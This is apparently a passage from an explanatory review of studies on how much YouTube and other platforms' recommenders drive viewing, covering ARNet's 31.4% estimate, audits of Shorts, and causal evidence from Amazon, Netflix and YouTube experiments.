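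Average views, likes and comments rose sharply after the first recommendation and then mostly levelled off, which Cakmak and colleagues interpret as popularity bias. But they found their starting videos through keyword searches, and a Short about a maritime dispute probably has fewer views than the Shorts most people watch. The recommendations also moved quickly from politics to entertainment, so views would have risen even if the recommender had ignored popularity within each subject. The same rise in the general set is better evidence of bias, because most of those videos were entertainment from the start. Even for that set, though, they did not compare recommendations with what people watch when they choose for themselves.

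Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, compared recommendations for Shorts and ordinary videos, starting from searches about the South China Sea. As they followed the recommendations, the videos' popularity rose gradually for ordinary videos and steeply for Shorts. They conclude that the Shorts recommender favours popular videos more strongly. However, they followed several recommendations from every ordinary video and only a single chain of Shorts, and Shorts tend to get more views anyway. Either difference could partly explain the steeper rise.

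Both audits used viewers with no history, so popular videos were a sensible first guess at what to recommend. A viewer's behavior can quickly change those recommendations. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) compared two simulated viewers. One skipped every Short after three seconds, and the other watched for up to a minute when the title matched a topic. For broad topics about Russia, the second viewer's recommendations were about twice as relevant across 50 videos. For the South China Sea, they were only 14% more relevant, and most recommendations were off topic in every case. The experiment did not measure popularity, so it is unclear whether viewers who show an interest in a subject also get less popular videos.

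## Estimating how many views come from recommendations

In the second half of the 2019 paper, Wu and colleagues estimate how many views come from recommendation links. Their model, ARNet, predicts a video's daily views from its own recent views and from the views of the videos that link to it. They use the part of the prediction that depends on the linking videos as their estimate of what recommendations contribute.

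### Persistent links

Many links in the Vevo network were too short-lived for this estimate. The team first filtered links by views. The video receiving a link had to average at least 100 views a day, and the video linking to it needed at least 1% as many views, because a video with far fewer views could hardly affect it.

They then smoothed the links over time, counting a link as present on a given day if it appeared on at least four of the seven days centred on that day. This fills short gaps in steady links and removes links that appear only occasionally. A link present on all 63 days after smoothing is a *persistent link*. To see how strict this rule was, the team simulated links that appeared at random. Links with a 90% chance of appearing each day counted as persistent 92% of the time, and those with a 50% chance never did.

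This left 52,758 persistent links from 28,657 source videos to 13,710 target videos. Another 694,617 links met the view thresholds but were not persistent. About 64% of the persistent links joined two videos by the same artist.

The team also tested whether the views of linked videos changed together, after removing trends and the weekly cycle. They found a statistically significant correlation for 50.2% of persistent links, 40.9% of short-lived links and 22.1% of random unlinked pairs. If the unlinked pairs were truly unrelated, only about 5% of them should have shown a significant correlation. The views of many music videos therefore seem to rise and fall together without a direct link. This matters because ARNet estimates the effect of links from such joint movements.

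### The ARNet equation

ARNet predicts the views of video v on day t as the sum of two parts:

[α₁ × y_v(t−1) + … + α₇ × y_v(t−7)] + [the sum of β_uv × y_u(t) over all videos u that link to v]

- y_v(t−1) is the number of views v had the day before, y_v(t−2) the number two days before, and so on.
- The weights α₁ to α₇ set how much each of the past seven days counts. Seven days cover the weekly cycle.
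- y_u(t) is the number of views that a linking video u has on day t itself.
- β_uv is the strength of the link from u to v. It lies between 0 and 1, and the team interprets it as the probability that someone watching u goes on to v.

Suppose a video's own history predicts 700 views today. Two videos link to it, one with 2,000 views and a link strength of 0.10, the other with 5,000 views and a strength of 0.02. They add 200 and 100 views, so ARNet predicts 1,000. The network contribution ratio is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.30.

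The equation can't fully separate the views that come from recommendations from the rest. Wu and colleagues think of the history part as "initial" views, from people who arrive out of their own interest, and the link part as "subsequent" views, from people who follow a recommendation. But if a link brings 300 viewers every day, last week's views already include them, and the model can predict them from history alone. It can identify the link's effect only from changes in the linking video's views.

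The estimated strengths of individual links also need careful interpretation. They tended to be highest when the linking video had about 1% or 40% of the views of the video it linked to, and very low when it had more views than that video. The team concludes that viewers prefer to click on more popular videos, which would help popular videos become more popular. But part of this pattern is due to arithmetic. If a linking video has 100 times as many views as the video it links to, a strength above 0.01 would predict more views than that video gets. If it has only 1% as many, a strength of 1 would add only 1% to the other video's views, so it is hard to distinguish a strong link from a weak one in the data.

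### How well it predicts

The team trained ARNet on eight weeks of data and predicted daily views for the ninth. They measured error as the gap between predicted and actual views, as a percentage of the average of the two. Repeating the previous week's views gave an error of 10.3%. A recurrent neural network, a more flexible model that used only each video's own history, had an error of 9.99%, and ARNet had 9.02%. ARNet's error was 9.66% lower than the recurrent network's, but the gain was small in absolute terms, about one percentage point.

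The comparison also gave ARNet an advantage. To predict a video's views on a given day, its equation needs the linking videos' views on that same day, which nobody making a real forecast would know. *Radflow* (Tran, Mathews and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the same laboratory with Xie as a co-author, confirms that the 2019 test supplied the true values. The rival models had no information from that day. If a holiday raised the views of all music videos, ARNet's predictions could rise with the linking videos' views even if nobody followed a link.

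Radflow, the laboratory's successor to ARNet, had an error of 8.42 without links, 8.33 with links and forecasts of the linking videos' views, and 7.67 with links and those videos' true same-day views. Links therefore help a real forecast only slightly, because most of the improvement comes from same-day views that are not yet known when the forecast is made.

### What the 31.4% covers

The network contribution ratio, the share of a video's views that ARNet attributes to recommendations, averaged 31.4%. This average covers only the 13,710 videos with persistent links pointing to them. They made up less than a quarter of the dataset's videos but received 245.3 million of its 310 million daily views. ARNet attributes 78.6 million views a day to links, which is 32% of these videos' views and about 25% of all views in the dataset. It gives no estimate for the other videos.

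Of the views attributed to links, 85.9% came from videos by the same artist. For the average video, that means about 27% of all views came from the artist's other videos and about 4% from other artists' videos. Someone who plays one Adele song after another may have wanted to hear Adele anyway, so the 4% is more relevant to whether recommendations introduce people to new music, although it leaves out links from artists outside Vevo.

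The estimate also depends on the model. Radflow estimates the network's contribution at about 4% for Vevo videos with 1,000 views a day. But it works with the logarithm of views, so this percentage may not be comparable with ARNet's.

### Removing recommendations from the model

Wu and colleagues then asked which artists would lose most if YouTube turned off its recommendations. They subtracted the views attributed to links from each video's actual views, added up the remainder for each of 2,340 artists, and compared the artists' ranks with and without the views from links.

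Most ranks changed little. About 59% of artists ranked lower with recommendations than without them, but by less than five percentile points. However, 70 artists gained far more than others of similar popularity. The American rapper J-Kwon gained the most, rising 26 points.

The team noticed many indie and hip hop artists among the 70 and concluded that the recommender can lead users to niche artists. But some of these artists are too popular to be called niche. The most popular names in the indie group include The Police, whom the team counted as indie because the band matched the keyword "new wave". The hip hop group includes Pharrell Williams and Mark Ronson, whose "Uptown Funk" was the seventh most viewed video in the dataset. J-Kwon is probably a better example of a niche artist.

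The exercise also assumes that nobody who lost a recommendation would have searched for the song instead. Because most of the attributed views come from other songs by the same artist, an artist can gain just by having several songs that fans play in a row.

### Why the estimate is not causal

When Adele released "Hello", views of her older songs jumped too, perhaps through links and perhaps because people heard the news and searched for them. An awards show or a tour could cause a similar joint rise. ARNet would tend to attribute such a rise to the links, whatever its cause.

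Other errors push the estimate down. ARNet leaves out short-lived links and links from videos outside the dataset. It also counts views from YouTube's homepage as initial views, even though the homepage is full of recommendations. The public data don't show whether these errors outweigh the effect of shared events, so the 31.4% could be too high or too low.

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) call the Adele problem "correlated demand" in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, and they found a way to address it on Amazon. Someone shopping for winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. The researchers used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people, which showed whether each visit to a product page came from a recommendation or from elsewhere, such as a search. They looked for days when visits to one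 product suddenly rose at least fivefold while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. On those days, any extra clicks on the recommendations were unlikely to reflect a wider rise in demand.

Suppose 1,000 extra visits to the gloves bring 30 extra clicks on the hat, a rate of 3%. If 12 of every 100 visitors normally click on the hat, the recommendation can have caused only about three of those 12 clicks. Across more than 4,000 such events, Sharma and colleagues estimated that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would have happened anyway.

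That result applies to the people who arrive during a surge. They may want one particular product and browse less than other visitors, in which case the method understates the effect of recommendations. Shopping also differs from listening to music, where autoplay can play the next song without a click. The 75% therefore can't be used to correct ARNet's estimate. Wu and colleagues also couldn't have used the same method, because YouTube's public data doesn't separate searches from recommendations.

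### How much viewing starts with a recommendation

Zhou, Khemmarat and Gao (2010) had already counted where YouTube's views came from. They found that search was the largest source overall, but that related videos were the main source for most individual videos. Both can be true if searches bring large numbers of people to a minority of videos. Wu and colleagues cite the study's figure for related videos as just under 30% of views, which is close to their own estimate. This agreement supports their estimate less than it might seem to, because Zhou and colleagues counted referrals across YouTube, while Wu and colleagues inferred them for popular music videos eight years later.

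YouTube's own figure is much higher. In January 2018 its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said recommendations drive 70% of watch time, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018). CBS News' *CES* (2018) gave the figure from the same talk as "more than 75 percent". In a later post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, YouTube says recommendations bring more viewing than subscriptions or search.

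These figures don't contradict ARNet's 31.4%, because they measure different things. Mohan's figure is a share of time, not views, and covers all of YouTube. It probably also includes the homepage, which YouTube describes as one of the two main places for recommendations. Both Mohan's figure and the 2010 figure measure how people reached a video, not whether they would have watched that video, or another one, without the recommendation.

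YouTube's post contains a hint that recommendations have a causal effect on views. When the company added watch time to its recommender in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. That is a large drop for a new ranking rule, though YouTube describes no control group. YouTube also reports that in the United States, demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, cut the watch time they got from recommendations to non-subscribers by 70%. Some viewers may have found the same videos in other ways.

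### Experiments with recommendations

The best recent estimate of what a recommender adds to total viewing comes from Netflix. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, most of them Netflix employees, modelled the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles. They checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed how often different kinds of titles appeared. According to the model, replacing the recommender would reduce engagement, which they measure by whether people watch a title for a minimum time each day, by:

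- 4% with the type of system Netflix used ten years earlier;
- 12% with recommendations based only on popularity;
- 16% with random recommendations.

In the last case, the homepage is still full of suggestions, and people could still search or continue a series. The 16% therefore measures the value of choosing recommendations well, not of having them at all. YouTube has billions of videos, so random suggestions would probably be far less useful there, and the loss could be greater.

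The Netflix study also supports the Amazon study's warning about counting clicks. Zielnicki and colleagues compared people to whom Netflix recommended a title with average users to whom it did not. The first group was much more likely to watch the title, but 51.3% of the difference arose because they were already more inclined to watch it. Another 41.9% arose because the recommendation had a larger effect on them than it would have had on others. Only the remaining 6.8% was the effect of showing the title regardless of who saw it. The recommender has a larger causal role in these results than in the Amazon study's, but the Netflix percentages are shares of a difference in the chance of watching, while the Amazon percentage is a share of clicks.

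Most of the causal research on YouTube is about politics. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used the viewing histories of Americans from 2021 and 2022. For each of 125 people, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the others chose from the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion.

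The accounts that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan on average than those seen by the account that copied the person. The gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right material. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences matter more than the recommender. This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's suggestions alone would have led these people to more extreme videos. But the real histories probably included videos people had found through recommendations, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate their preferences. It also measures how partisan the videos were, not how many people watched them.

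Browsing panels follow real people over time. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022) combined the viewing histories of 1,181 Americans with the recommendations YouTube had shown them. It found that subscriptions and links from other sites were important routes to those channels. This fits the result from the automated accounts, but it concerns a small part of YouTube, and subscriptions may be less important for finding music. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested in experiments whether slanted recommendations polarise people. The effects on opinions were small, but recommendations could still have a large effect on what people watch.

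An experiment on total viewing would have to track what people do outside the list of suggestions too. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a test on a purpose-built video platform, where each participant saw suggestions similar to the current video at one time and more varied ones at another. Similar suggestions lengthened sessions. With varied ones, people returned to the main feed more often but left the platform at about the same rate. A video can therefore lose the views that came through links while the platform keeps much of its audience.

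MIT CSAIL's *The Personalization Experiment* comes closer to the missing test on YouTube. Its browser extension can replace some of a volunteer's personalised suggestions with generic ones and record which videos the person clicks on. MIT CSAIL describes the design but reports no results. The test would measure the effect of personalisation rather than of recommendations as a whole, because the volunteers would still see recommendations.
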